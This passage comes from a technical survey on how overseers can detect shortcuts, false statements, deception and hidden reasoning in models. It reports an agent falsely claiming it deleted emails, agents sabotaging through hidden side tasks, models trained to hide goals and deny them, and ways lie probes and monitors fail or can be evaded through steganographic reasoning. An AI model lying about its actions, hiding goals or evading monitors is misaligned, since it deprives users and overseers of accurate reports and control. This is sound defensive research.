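1. Train a model without any forbidden regions.
2. For each training example, mark the parts of the input whose gradient is at least some share of the largest one, often 67%.
3. Train a new model with those parts forbidden.
4. Add the new model's strongest gradients to the marks and repeat, until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

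An expert then examines the models and chooses one. On the coloured images, the second model found the other rule, and the third had noisy gradients and low accuracy. On the digits with grey squares, one repetition restored normal accuracy, but by the last repetition some models were using the squares again. On newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, the most important words changed from model to model. Training accuracy mostly stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable.

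This helps somewhat with shortcuts that nobody suspects. But each new model is prevented from using whatever evidence the earlier models used, right or wrong. If the first model had relied on the leak, the second would have to rely on something worse, so someone who can recognise the right evidence still has to choose among the models.

### Penalties on other maps and on concepts

A loss can include explanations other than the gradient. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, suggested decision trees, similar examples and abstract concepts. Recent work on image transformers uses maps that follow information through all the layers.

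Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, used a language model to propose visual concepts for each class, such as "long beak" for a bird, and a segmentation program to find the regions showing them in the training pictures. They then fine-tuned image classifiers to have high relevance inside these regions and low relevance outside, while keeping the classifiers' original answers. They computed relevance with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation made for transformers. The procedure used 1,500 pictures, three from each of 500 classes.

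On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that standard classifiers get wrong, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points for the 500 classes used in fine-tuning and 8.0 points for the classes left out. On ordinary test pictures, it rose by less than half a point. The gain on the unseen classes is good evidence that the models changed how they use backgrounds in general. The size of the gain is less certain, because Elisha and colleagues report accuracies from 24.1% to 27.8% for the same fine-tuned transformer on ImageNet-A across their experiments, compared with 16.1% before fine-tuning.

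Most of that benefit came from penalizing reliance on the background. Removing the penalty for relevance outside the concepts lowered the same transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 24.1% to 19.1%. When the reward for relevance inside the concepts was removed instead, accuracy on ImageNet-A did not change, though accuracy on artistic pictures fell by two points.

Some shortcuts have no location to mark. If all the X-rays of one age group are slightly too bright, the forbidden region is the whole picture. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, therefore penalise a concept vector instead. Their cost is

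(∇*f*(*z*) · *v*)²,

where *f*(*z*) is the model's output as a function of the activation *z*, and *v* is the concept vector for the shortcut. This is the square of the concept sensitivity that TCAV uses. On brightened X-rays, an older image network named VGG-16 estimated bone age correctly 49.8% of the time. Ross's penalty left this at 49.8%, while the concept penalty raised it to 77.7%, close to the 78.8% on normal X-rays. It also added only about 20% to the training time, compared with 73% for Ross's penalty, because it needs gradients only back to one layer.

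The concept penalty can apply to a single class. Dreyer and colleagues taught a model to ignore a timestamp when identifying a fish, but let it keep using similar features to recognise digital clocks. The repair sometimes reduced accuracy on clean data. One skin-lesion classifier's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 78.7%, perhaps because the vector also contained useful information.

The choice of vector made a large difference. Dreyer and colleagues added the shortcut to pictures and measured how closely each vector matched the average change in activations. In VGG-16, the best vector had a cosine similarity above 0.9, while vectors from logistic regression and similar classifiers stayed below 0.6. With yes-or-no labels, their best vector is the difference of means, which was the worst at detecting objects against new backgrounds. Both results can hold because the direction that best separates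 two groups can differ from the direction in which adding a shortcut moves the activations.

For the triage model, the overseer should penalise the direction for the Safety Office, not the one for danger, which the decision ought to use. The choice of layer also matters, because Dreyer and colleagues freeze every layer up to the one where they measure the concept, so that the vector keeps its meaning. If those layers have already mixed the sender into the danger score, a penalty on the Safety Office direction can't undo that. Penalising one vector may also not be enough. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) splits a concept direction in a language model into a part shared across settings and parts specific to each setting, and a model penalised on the shared part could still use the specific ones.

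A person can also supply corrections during training. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) presents CAIPI, a method in which the program picks an example and shows its prediction with an explanation. The person corrects the label if the prediction is wrong, or the explanation if only the explanation is wrong, and the program refits the model. This concentrates human effort on mistakes, but early explanations can be very poor because the model has learned so little.

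### Changing the data instead

An overseer who knows that the model relies on the sender may not need an attribution map. They can collect more messages in which cleaners report leaks and the Safety Office sends holiday rotas, until the sender no longer predicts the label. They can also copy each message, swap the sender and keep the label. Both remedies act on the model's answers, so they don't depend on an attribution method being right.

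*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) compared several of these options on pictures of digits, plant leaves and skin lesions. The digits had a coloured decoy beside them, the leaves had a background that revealed the label, and half of the harmless lesions had a colourful patch beside them. The table gives each model's accuracy on the group of pictures it handled worst.

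| Training | Digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Extra weight on the worst group | 28.1% | 58.0% | 58.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Penalty on another attribution method (CDEP) | 10.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
| Random noise in the forbidden region | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Most harmful changes to the forbidden region | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
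| Most harmful changes and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

Heo and colleagues search for the edit to the forbidden region that most increases the prediction loss, within a set limit, and train the model to answer correctly despite that edit. This training beat the gradient penalty on all three tasks. Combining it with the penalty helped most on the digits, where the decoy filled half the picture and the search had too many pixels to cover. Giving extra weight to the worst group worked less well, but it used only group labels, while the other methods had a mask for each picture.

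In medical imaging, rebalancing is hard to improve on. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compared rebalancing with methods that separate the diagnosis from the shortcut inside the model. Combining such a method with rebalancing did better than rebalancing alone in only one case. An overseer should therefore try rebalancing first and judge more elaborate methods against it.

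These remedies also require someone to know what the shortcut is, as the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out for many methods. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) tries to avoid the need for group labels. It finds features that the model relies on too heavily, then retrains the model so that those features lead to high losses.

### A good map after training on maps

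Before retraining, a map that highlights the leak is some evidence that the model uses it. After retraining with a penalty on that map, a missing highlight may show only that the training changed the map. Training on a model's written reasoning raises a similar problem.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested this in a transformer that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. They trained it so that its attribution map, computed with one method, matched the words people had marked as evidence, then checked the result with other attribution methods. In "added cost" training, disagreement with the marks was one part of the loss. In "forced" training, the disagreement had to be close to the lowest achievable value. The map columns give AUROC for telling marked words from unmarked ones. The last two columns give F1 for classifying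 reviews like those in training and longer reviews from elsewhere.

| Training | Last-layer attention | Attention over all layers | Gradient times input | DecompX | F1, similar reviews | F1, other reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.356 | 0.279 | 0.507 | 0.575 | 94.4% | 91.0% |
| Last-layer attention, added cost | 0.786 | 0.279 | 0.506 | 0.578 | 94.3% | 93.1% |
| Last-layer attention, forced | 0.876 | 0.282 | 0.515 | 0.568 | 94.5% | 90.6% |
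| Attention over all layers, forced | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.676 | 0.813 | 91.1% | 89.6% |
| Gradient times input, forced | 0.639 | 0.429 | 0.815 | 0.648 | 91.6% | 75.8% |

Training on last-layer attention more than doubled that map's score but left the others almost unchanged, including DecompX, which traces contributions through the whole model. The model could still use unmarked words in its lower layers, which the penalty didn't cover. In the factory message, an earlier layer could bring in the sender's name and the last layer could then attend only to "leaking", so the trained map would look perfect even though the model had used the name.

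The other maps changed substantially only when Ferreira and colleagues forced agreement on a map that covers all the layers. Those models relied more on the marked words but classified reviews less accurately. The small gain on other reviews from last-layer attention came mostly from having fewer bad training runs. It can't have come from much greater reliance on the marked words, because the other maps didn't change substantially in that case.

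A gradient penalty has its own loophole, because it measures the slope only at the training examples. Suppose the sender's contribution to the log-odds changes from 1.6*s* to

1.6(3*s*² − 2*s*³).

The slope is now zero at *s* = 0 and at *s* = 1, the only two values that occur, so the penalty is zero. But the contribution is still 0 for the Catering Office and 1.6 for the Safety Office, so the model gives the same answers as before, even though its gradient map no longer shows the sender. Heo and colleagues saw this happen in a small network they trained to ignore one of two inputs. The network's gradient for that input was near zero at every training point, but its answers varied with that input between those points. Making the whole model smoother fixed this, but too much smoothing can reduce accuracy.

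Viviano and colleagues also found the opposite mismatch, in which models improved but their maps did not. They trained networks to detect enlarged hearts and pneumonia in chest X-rays. For enlarged hearts, 90% of the sick patients in the training data came from one collection of X-rays and 10% from another, and the test data reversed these shares. For pneumonia, the misleading cue was instead the direction from which the X-ray was taken. The table gives AUROC on the reversed test data and the overlap between an integrated gradients map and the marked region.

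| Training | Hearts, AUROC | Hearts, overlap | Pneumonia, AUROC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Pixels outside the mask shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Same activations with and without shuffling | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Ross's penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

For pneumonia, the model that did best on the reversed data had the worst map. GradMask improved the map, but the model did no better than chance. Ross's penalty helped on neither task. These results may be partly due to the cue also lying inside the mask. A different machine can change how the lungs themselves look, so a model can rely on signs of the hospital while its map stays on the chest. On artificial pictures where the cue was a separate box, models with better maps were also more accurate.

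Retraining can also make a model worse when there was no fault to repair. When disease and collection were not linked, ordinary training reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the hearts, while the method that matches activations reached only 0.63. An overseer therefore needs good evidence of a shortcut before using that method.

### Checks that remain informative

The easiest check is a map from a different attribution method, provided that the method covers all the layers and wasn't used in the retraining. DecompX, for example, showed that a model hadn't changed even though its attention map had improved. A second gradient map adds little, because two methods that both depend on local gradients could miss the same loophole. Dreyer and colleagues report that the TCAV score for brightness fell from 0.86 to 0.52, where 0.5 means no consistent effect. But their loss had penalised the derivative that TCAV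 uses, so the improved accuracy on bright X-rays is much better evidence. Similarly, Elisha and colleagues report that the overlap between one transformer's maps and the objects rose from 60.5% to 72.9% after fine-tuning, but the improvement on classes outside the fine-tuning is better evidence.

Swapping the evidence tests the model's behaviour directly. With the curved formula above, replacing the Safety Office with the Catering Office would still lower the log-odds by 1.6, even if the gradient map looks clean. The overseer should also swap the leak for a healthy pump, because a model that classifies every message as urgent would pass a test that swaps only the sender. If the retraining used swapped senders, the test should use names the model has not seen as senders.

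Testing on data with the cue reversed shows whether the repair works across many inputs. For the triage model, this data would be messages in which the Safety Office sends routine notices and everyone else reports emergencies. The overseer should look at each group separately. The gradient penalty raised the accuracy of Heo and colleagues' skin-lesion model on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but its accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. Average accuracy fell only from 77.3% to 76.4%, which would have hidden both changes.

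Such data lose their value as a test if the overseer also uses them to choose between retrained models. Viviano and colleagues selected their settings on validation data with the cue reversed, so their results may be better than an overseer without such data could achieve. Ordinary validation scores are a poor substitute, because Ferreira and colleagues found that neither accuracy nor agreement with the marked words on familiar reviews predicted which models would do well on unfamiliar ones. It is safer to divide the reversed data in two before retraining, use one half to choose a model, and test the chosen model once on the other half.

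## Locating false statements and deception in a transcript

The triage model's fault began in its input, but an overseer may also want to find where in a transcript a model misled someone, and most of the text to inspect is then the model's own. Suppose a user asks an agent, a model that acts by calling software tools, to delete 40 old emails. The mail service rejects the request because the agent has used up its quota, but the agent reports, "I deleted all 40 emails." *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real case, in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro exhausted its quota, deleted nothing and told the user that every eligible thread was gone.

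A detector could look for four different things in such a transcript:

- **A false token.** The word "deleted" makes the sentence false, whatever the agent believed.
- **A statement the model believes false.** The agent had received the refusal, so it had the information that its report was wrong. An agent that misread the refusal might write the same sentence in good faith.
- **An intent to deceive.** This doesn't require a falsehood. "I've gone through your old emails" could be true and still mislead the user.
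- **Talk of deception.** If the emails were about a fraud trial, a deception concept might fire all over the transcript of a perfectly honest agent.

The evidence also has two parts, the false claim and the proof that it is false, and they may be far apart. A map that highlights "deleted" locates the claim, but the proof is in the mail service's refusal, perhaps many pages earlier.

### Probes that mark the false words

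The first target is the easiest to label. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find invented names, dates, citations and similar details in long answers. They chose entities because each one occupies specific tokens, whereas checking a whole claim usually means rewording it, which loses the link to the original words.

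To make the labels, Obeso and colleagues asked models for detailed answers to thousands of factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model since superseded, then picked out the entities in the answers and searched the web for support. An entity counted as hallucinated if the search contradicted it or found too little evidence for it. These labels contain many errors. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When they planted 904 errors in passages from Wikipedia, the procedure caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

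A label covers the whole entity, but often only part of it is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may lie in the last digits alone. The training loss therefore has two parts:

*L* = (1 − *ω*) Σᵢ *wᵢ* ℓ(*yᵢ*, *pᵢ*) + *ω* Σₛ ℓ(*yₛ*, max *pᵢ* in *s*).

Here *pᵢ* is the probe's probability that token *i* belongs to a hallucinated entity, *yᵢ* is the token's label, *yₛ* is the label of entity *s*, and ℓ is the ordinary logistic regression loss. The weight *wᵢ* is 10 inside an entity and 1 elsewhere. Suppose a hallucinated entity has three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Before weighting, the first part of the loss is 2.30 + 2.30 + 0.11 = 4.71, mostly from the two tokens with a probability of 0.1. The second part uses only the highest probability, so it is 0.11. During training, *ω* rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token at first and later mainly from the most informative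 one.

The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. Semantic entropy, the comparison method, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. The last column gives results with small trainable adapters added to the model's layers, which improve detection but slightly change the model.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
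| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematical solutions | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The medical and mathematical tests used kinds of material absent from the training data, so the probes had learned something fairly general. But at a false positive rate of 10%, even the probe with adapters caught only 72% of the hallucinated entities in long factual answers. Obeso and colleagues also scored only the labelled entities in these answers, each by its highest-scoring token, so stray highlights between entities did not lower the probe's score.

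The probes also don't reveal whether a model knew that it was inventing something. Their AUROC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 on text from other models, and Obeso and colleagues conclude that they mostly track general signs of factuality instead of signals specific to the model that wrote the text. Some false statements also contain no false entity for the probes to find. For example, "Einstein supervised Marie Curie's doctorate" names two real people and is wrong only about their relationship.

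*Try training token-level probes*, an undated research post, describes a much smaller experiment that located falsehoods more precisely. One Claude model wrote questions with right answers and wrong ones, such as "Located on the Seine River, the capital of France is London." Another Claude model marked the words that made each wrong answer false. About 100 answers remained after those with missing or empty labels were discarded. In held-out answers, a logistic regression probe on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, fired on the wrong words and almost nowhere else.

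For comparison, the experiment included a probe trained on the average activation of each answer. That probe's highest-scoring token was often the same in the right answer as in the wrong one, so it was useless for finding the error. The token-level probe also classified whole answers better, although it was trained on 114 statements and the averaged probe on more than 600. But the published examples are lightly selected, and the token-level probe had trouble with names that span several tokens and worked only partly on statements in a new format.

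A detector on a model that reads from left to right also can't recognise an error until the model has read the words that make the statement false. In "The human heart has two chambers", a person would mark "two" as the wrong word, but the probe can't recognise the error until "chambers", because the sentence could have continued with "two atria". An overseer should therefore accept a highlight at the end of the false phrase as well as on the wrong word itself.

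### Asking the agent after every action

To reach the second target, one needs a definition of what a model believes. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, count a model as believing a statement in any of three cases:

1. The text it has read contains clear evidence for the statement, such as a tool's output.
2. The model makes the statement reliably once nothing pressures it to say otherwise.
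3. The model could not have done well in training without learning the statement.

A knowing falsehood is a statement that contradicts something the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues call it contextual if the transcript is enough to identify it, as in the email report, and introspective if an overseer needs to know something about the model itself.

Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect, so Hollinsworth and colleagues built their training data mainly from them. The dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and half of the transcripts contain a knowing falsehood. In about three quarters of the transcripts, someone asks the model a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the reply is either honest or a lie. An audit by another model estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong. Almost none of the text came from the models whose activations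 the probes read.

They tested the probes on agents that worked on a user's task while, in some runs, also following instructions to carry out a hidden side task. The procedure after each action is:

1. Insert a question, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?"
2. Write the agent's reply for it, once as "No." and once as "Yes."
3. Run the probe on both versions and subtract the score for "Yes." from the score for "No."

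If an agent has sabotaged something, "No." is the lie. Its score might be 0.9 and the score for "Yes." might be 0.2, a difference of 0.7. For an honest agent, the scores might be 0.3 and 0.4, a difference of −0.1. Subtracting removes the effect of anything that raises both scores equally, such as a suspicious topic.

On SHADE-Arena, a suite of sabotage tests, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest text monitor that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On a second suite, BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. These gaps are small, but at a false positive rate of 1% on BashArena, the probe flagged 73% of the positive steps and the text monitor flagged 35%. The thresholds for the probe and the monitor were set on the same steps used to measure these results, so thresholds fixed in advance might do worse. Hollinsworth and colleagues also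 gave maximum suspicion to the few steps that the text monitor declined to judge, which used up some of its allowed false positives.

The comparison also favours the probe because the text monitors couldn't see the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the conversation. The probe reads the agent's activations, which can reflect all of its instructions, including the side task. Detecting those instructions alone wouldn't give a perfect score, because the steps before the sabotage began counted as innocent, but it could still help separate sabotage runs from honest ones.

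This method shows roughly when sabotage began. The strongest probes read six layers, but only at the tokens of the inserted question and reply, so a high score doesn't show which command, file or message was responsible. The timing is approximate because another model labeled the start of the side task, and every later step in that run counted as positive, including harmless ones. A good result therefore shows that the probe can detect whether sabotage has already started. The first alarm in a run helps show when it started, but a later alarm doesn't mean that the latest action was harmful.

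An overseer still needs to replace part of the transcript to find the evidence behind a score. In the email case, they would change the mail service's refusal to a confirmation and ask the question again. If the agent's report no longer scores as a lie, the original score relied on the refusal.

Changing the wording of the question also moved a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on the smallest model, though the effect was usually slight on large models. For the long runs in BashArena, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" because vaguer questions produced more false alarms. A question this specific suits an overseer who already has a particular kind of misconduct in mind.

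### When an honest denial and a lie look the same

False statements that a model makes about itself are the harder test. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. They asked each version about its own goal, where the denial was a lie, and about goals it didn't have, where the denial was true. Nobody could reliably tell the lies from the true denials by reading them, since the same sentence is a lie from one version and honest from another.

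The probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight versions, 81% and 83% on two, and 63% on one whose goal was to do badly at mathematics. This is good evidence that a probe can detect some lies that the text doesn't reveal. But a simpler method, comparing the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No" after the question "Did you respond truthfully?", did about as well, with a median AUROC of 91.3% against 90.8% for the probe.

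One version steered business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, but behaved normally with customers on a free plan. The probe caught 94% of its false denials with business customers, at a false positive rate of 2%, but only 2% of those with free customers, although the model's weights were the same. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's free-plan persona may not "believe" that it has the goal. If so, an overseer who questions a model while a harmless persona is active could see no sign from the probe that the model deceives other people.

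They give a similar explanation for the failure on the mathematics version, and report that the AUROC rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. The AUROC may also have risen because the denial then contradicted the example, which made it the kind of contextual falsehood that dominated the probe's training.

### Concepts that usually accompany a lie

A lie detector can learn to respond to properties that often accompany lies, just as a horse detector can learn to respond to grass. In most training data, a lie is also an improbable answer or one that breaks an instruction. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built tests to separate these properties in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.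 The dataset contained 8,916 responses after human review.

They first scored each answer under the prompt that had produced it. The prompt alone then reveals which answers are false, so they also placed the true and false answers after the same persona prompt. Three further tests reversed the usual link between truth and another property:

- **Likelihood.** Examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes the wrong answer more probable than the right one.
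- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, for instance that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to say so.
- **Compliance.** The user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

The table gives AUROC for some of the probes on Llama-3.3-70B. An AUROC near 0 means the probe nearly always rated false answers as more honest than true ones.

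| What the probe learned from | Own prompt | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
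| Statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On this model, each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three added tests, and most failed on compliance. A score of 0.032 means the probe almost always rated answers like "[11]" as more honest than answers like "(13)".

The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data include questions where the system prompt calls for the wrong answer, so compliance no longer predicts truth. Its perfect scores on the three tests are unsurprising, since the researchers chose the training data with those problems in mind. Its score of 0.976 on the personas is better evidence, because the training data contained no such personas.

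The third row matters most for FIBS, because that probe also relies on a follow-up question. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, it was nearly perfect on all three added tests but scored only 0.171 when true and false answers shared a persona prompt. Passing the three tests is not enough, then, and some other property must have caused the low score. The FIBS probes were trained on far more varied data, so they may do better, but they were not among the eight tested. An overseer should run the same tests on them before relying on them.

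The two projects also disagree about whose belief determines whether a statement is a lie. For von Klinski and colleagues, a model lies when it contradicts what its ordinary assistant persona would say, even if it is playing a convinced flat-earther. Hollinsworth and colleagues are willing to treat the free-plan persona's denials as sincere. The overseer has to choose a definition before labelling any examples, because the same sentence can get opposite labels under the two definitions.

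### When truth and the expected answer coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies the most extreme version of this problem using a simple game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, and the model should tell the true bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival.

A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies could learn either the true bit or the prescribed answer, because the two are always equal there and the labels cannot distinguish them. They are always opposite in conversations with rivals, so a probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to exactly 1.

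Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals on every test trial. At the last layer, a probe trained only on trials with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit and 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on trials with both allies and rivals classified the true bit perfectly from the same activations, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

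Probes can be told apart only on cases where the candidate labels disagree, so checking them on more honest conversations doesn't help. With one prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, two probes both scored perfectly on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The experiment is narrow, since the prompt states the bit and the answer is a single token. A probe may therefore be reading a stored copy of the prompt. The probe trained on both groups also had about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers. There is no good evidence that the model used the direction the probe found, since adding it to the lying Gemma model's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths tested. The remedy also requires labelled examples of lies, which an overseer may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying.

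### Different lies and different detectors

A probe that detects one kind of lie may rank another kind backwards. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on direct fabrications and tested them on other lies by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. At the deeper of two layers, a logistic regression probe had an AUROC of 0.84 when the model lied about itself, for example about being human. When the model falsely denied knowing dangerous information, the AUROC was 0.13, meaning the probe mostly ranked these lies as more honest than the truth. A probe trained on some of those denials and tested on the rest reached 0.95, so the information needed to detect them was available.

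Moustafa and colleagues also trained probes separately on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The best type of training data depended on the test and the layer, and a mixture of all three was never the best. The result for the mixture seems to conflict with FIBS, where adding data kept improving detection, but the mixture came from only 1,000 examples and the probe was much simpler. Sparse autoencoder features didn't help either. On Gemma-2-27B, their average AUROC was within 0.04 of that for ordinary activations on every test. Moustafa and colleagues averaged activations over each response, so their results don't show how well either kind of detector finds a lie of a few words in a long answer.

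Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, try to detect the third target, intent. They show a model the same factual statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive, and train a probe to tell which instruction preceded it. They leave out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe is trained on "The blue whale is the…" without the words that would make it true or false.

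A probe's performance depends mostly on the instruction's wording, which explained 70.6% of the variation across 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B. The choice of facts explained 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues therefore wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and overt lies. Over ten datasets, the generic probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe reached 0.721, and choosing the best targeted probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797.

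The last figure is optimistic because they picked the best probe after seeing the results. When they picked the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, well above the 6% expected by chance but far from dependable. In artificial tests where they knew the kind of deception beforehand, the matching probe beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases. An overseer who knows what kind of deception to expect can probably gain something from a targeted probe, but should test it against the others.

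The fourth target, talk of deception, accounts for some of the generic probe's mistakes. The probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer about Boeing as deceptive. The prompt had told the model to protect the company's reputation, even by omitting information, and a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX. The probe for overt lies classified the answer correctly. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the generic probe treats the truth as deceptive when a role calls for a lie, which would be another case of the compliance problem.

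To check for this fault before deployment, the overseer can give the agent a folder of emails about a fraud trial, ask for an honest summary, and then edit one statement in the summary to make it false. A useful detector should respond much more strongly to that change than to the subject of the emails.

### False alarms in 10,000 turns

A high AUROC can hide poor performance at the strict thresholds that monitoring requires. Zhang and colleagues give an example. They built 477 versions of everyday office and shopping tasks that put pressure on the agent, such as through an order from an authority, a broken file or a limit on searches. Another model compared each agent's reports with a record of its actions. An honest report of a failure didn't count as deception.

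They then fed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, a different model from the agents, and trained a probe on its activations to detect explicit false claims. They scored each run by its highest token score. On 37 Gemini runs with false claims and 295 without, the probe's AUROC was 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a false positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%.

The table assumes that the overseer's transcripts contain 10,000 neutral turns and ten deceptive runs. The false positive rate is measured per neutral turn, so a rate of 2% produces 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 false alarms. The catch rate is the share of deceptive runs that are caught.

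| False positive rate | Deceptive runs caught, out of 10 | False alarms in 10,000 neutral turns | False alarms per deceptive run caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9 | 100 | 53 |
| 2% | 5.7 | 200 | 35 |
| 5% | 10 | 500 | 50 |

The strictest threshold removes a larger share of the true alarms than of the false ones, so it isn't the most efficient here. These rates are rough because there were only 37 deceptive runs. The probe caught 7 of them at the strictest threshold and 21 at the next, so a few different runs would change the comparison.

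The runs in these tests averaged 16 turns, so 10,000 turns are about 625 runs. If false alarms were independent across turns, a rate of 2% per turn would flag 1 − 0.98¹⁶ = 28% of honest runs at least once. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower that share.

The probe did worse when Zhang and colleagues combined it with probes for concealment and evasive wording. Together, the probes caught 35.9% of deceptive runs at a false positive rate of 2%. Because the activations came from GLM, they can't show what Gemini believed or intended. The probe can only detect what GLM can work out from the transcript, such as a claim of success that follows an error message.

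## Checking reasoning that may be hidden or encoded

An overseer who wants to know whether the email agent meant to mislead the user could also read its chain of thought. This works only if the agent writes down the reasoning it relies on, in words an outsider can follow. If it doesn't, a concept detector may still find the missing reasoning in the activations, but its results are easy to misinterpret.

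### Four kinds of concealment

Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, separate four behaviours that people often confuse:

- **Unfaithful reasoning.** The written reasoning doesn't match the reasoning that produced the answer. For example, the agent writes that it is checking dates when it has already settled on claiming success.
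- **Encoded reasoning.** The model works through a problem in text that outsiders can't read, and makes no attempt to look innocent. The overseer sees gibberish where the plan should be.
- **Steganographic reasoning.** The model works through a problem in text that appears to be about something else. Its notes on sorting a mailbox would also hold the steps of a different calculation, which it reads back as it goes.
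- **Steganographic messaging.** The model hides information it already has in ordinary text, perhaps for another agent to read, but does no computing in that text.

Current models learn steganographic reasoning much less readily than encoded reasoning or messaging, although some learned it after long training or on a task that made hiding unusually easy. Other researchers define these terms differently, and some use "encoded" and "steganographic" as synonyms.

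When a model's written reasoning is unfaithful, there may be nothing in the text to decode, because the reasoning that produced the answer happened in the activations. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores a chain of thought on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). The paper treats both as separate from faithfulness. A model could write a clear and complete argument for an answer it reached in another way.

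### When a concept fires on unrelated words

Suppose the agent writes, "Next I'll go through the folders by date," and a detector for concealment fires on "folders". The agent may be hiding something in its wording, but there are more ordinary explanations.

If one of the emails asks the user to keep a birthday party secret, attention could have carried that information to "folders", as it carried sentiment to commas in film reviews. The detector could also be responding to the word itself, if its training examples included many hidden folders. Or the agent could be planning its false report while it writes about folders, without using that text in its planning.

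There is evidence that this last possibility is realistic. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to answer without writing any reasoning. When the testers added meaningless filler to competition mathematics problems, the model's score rose from 77.1% by up to 12.4 percentage points. The testers had written the filler, so the model can't have hidden anything in it. The score probably rose because the extra tokens gave the model more positions at which to compute, and mathematical concepts could well fire on such filler. On one test of strategic scheming, however, more filler lowered the score by up to 14 points.

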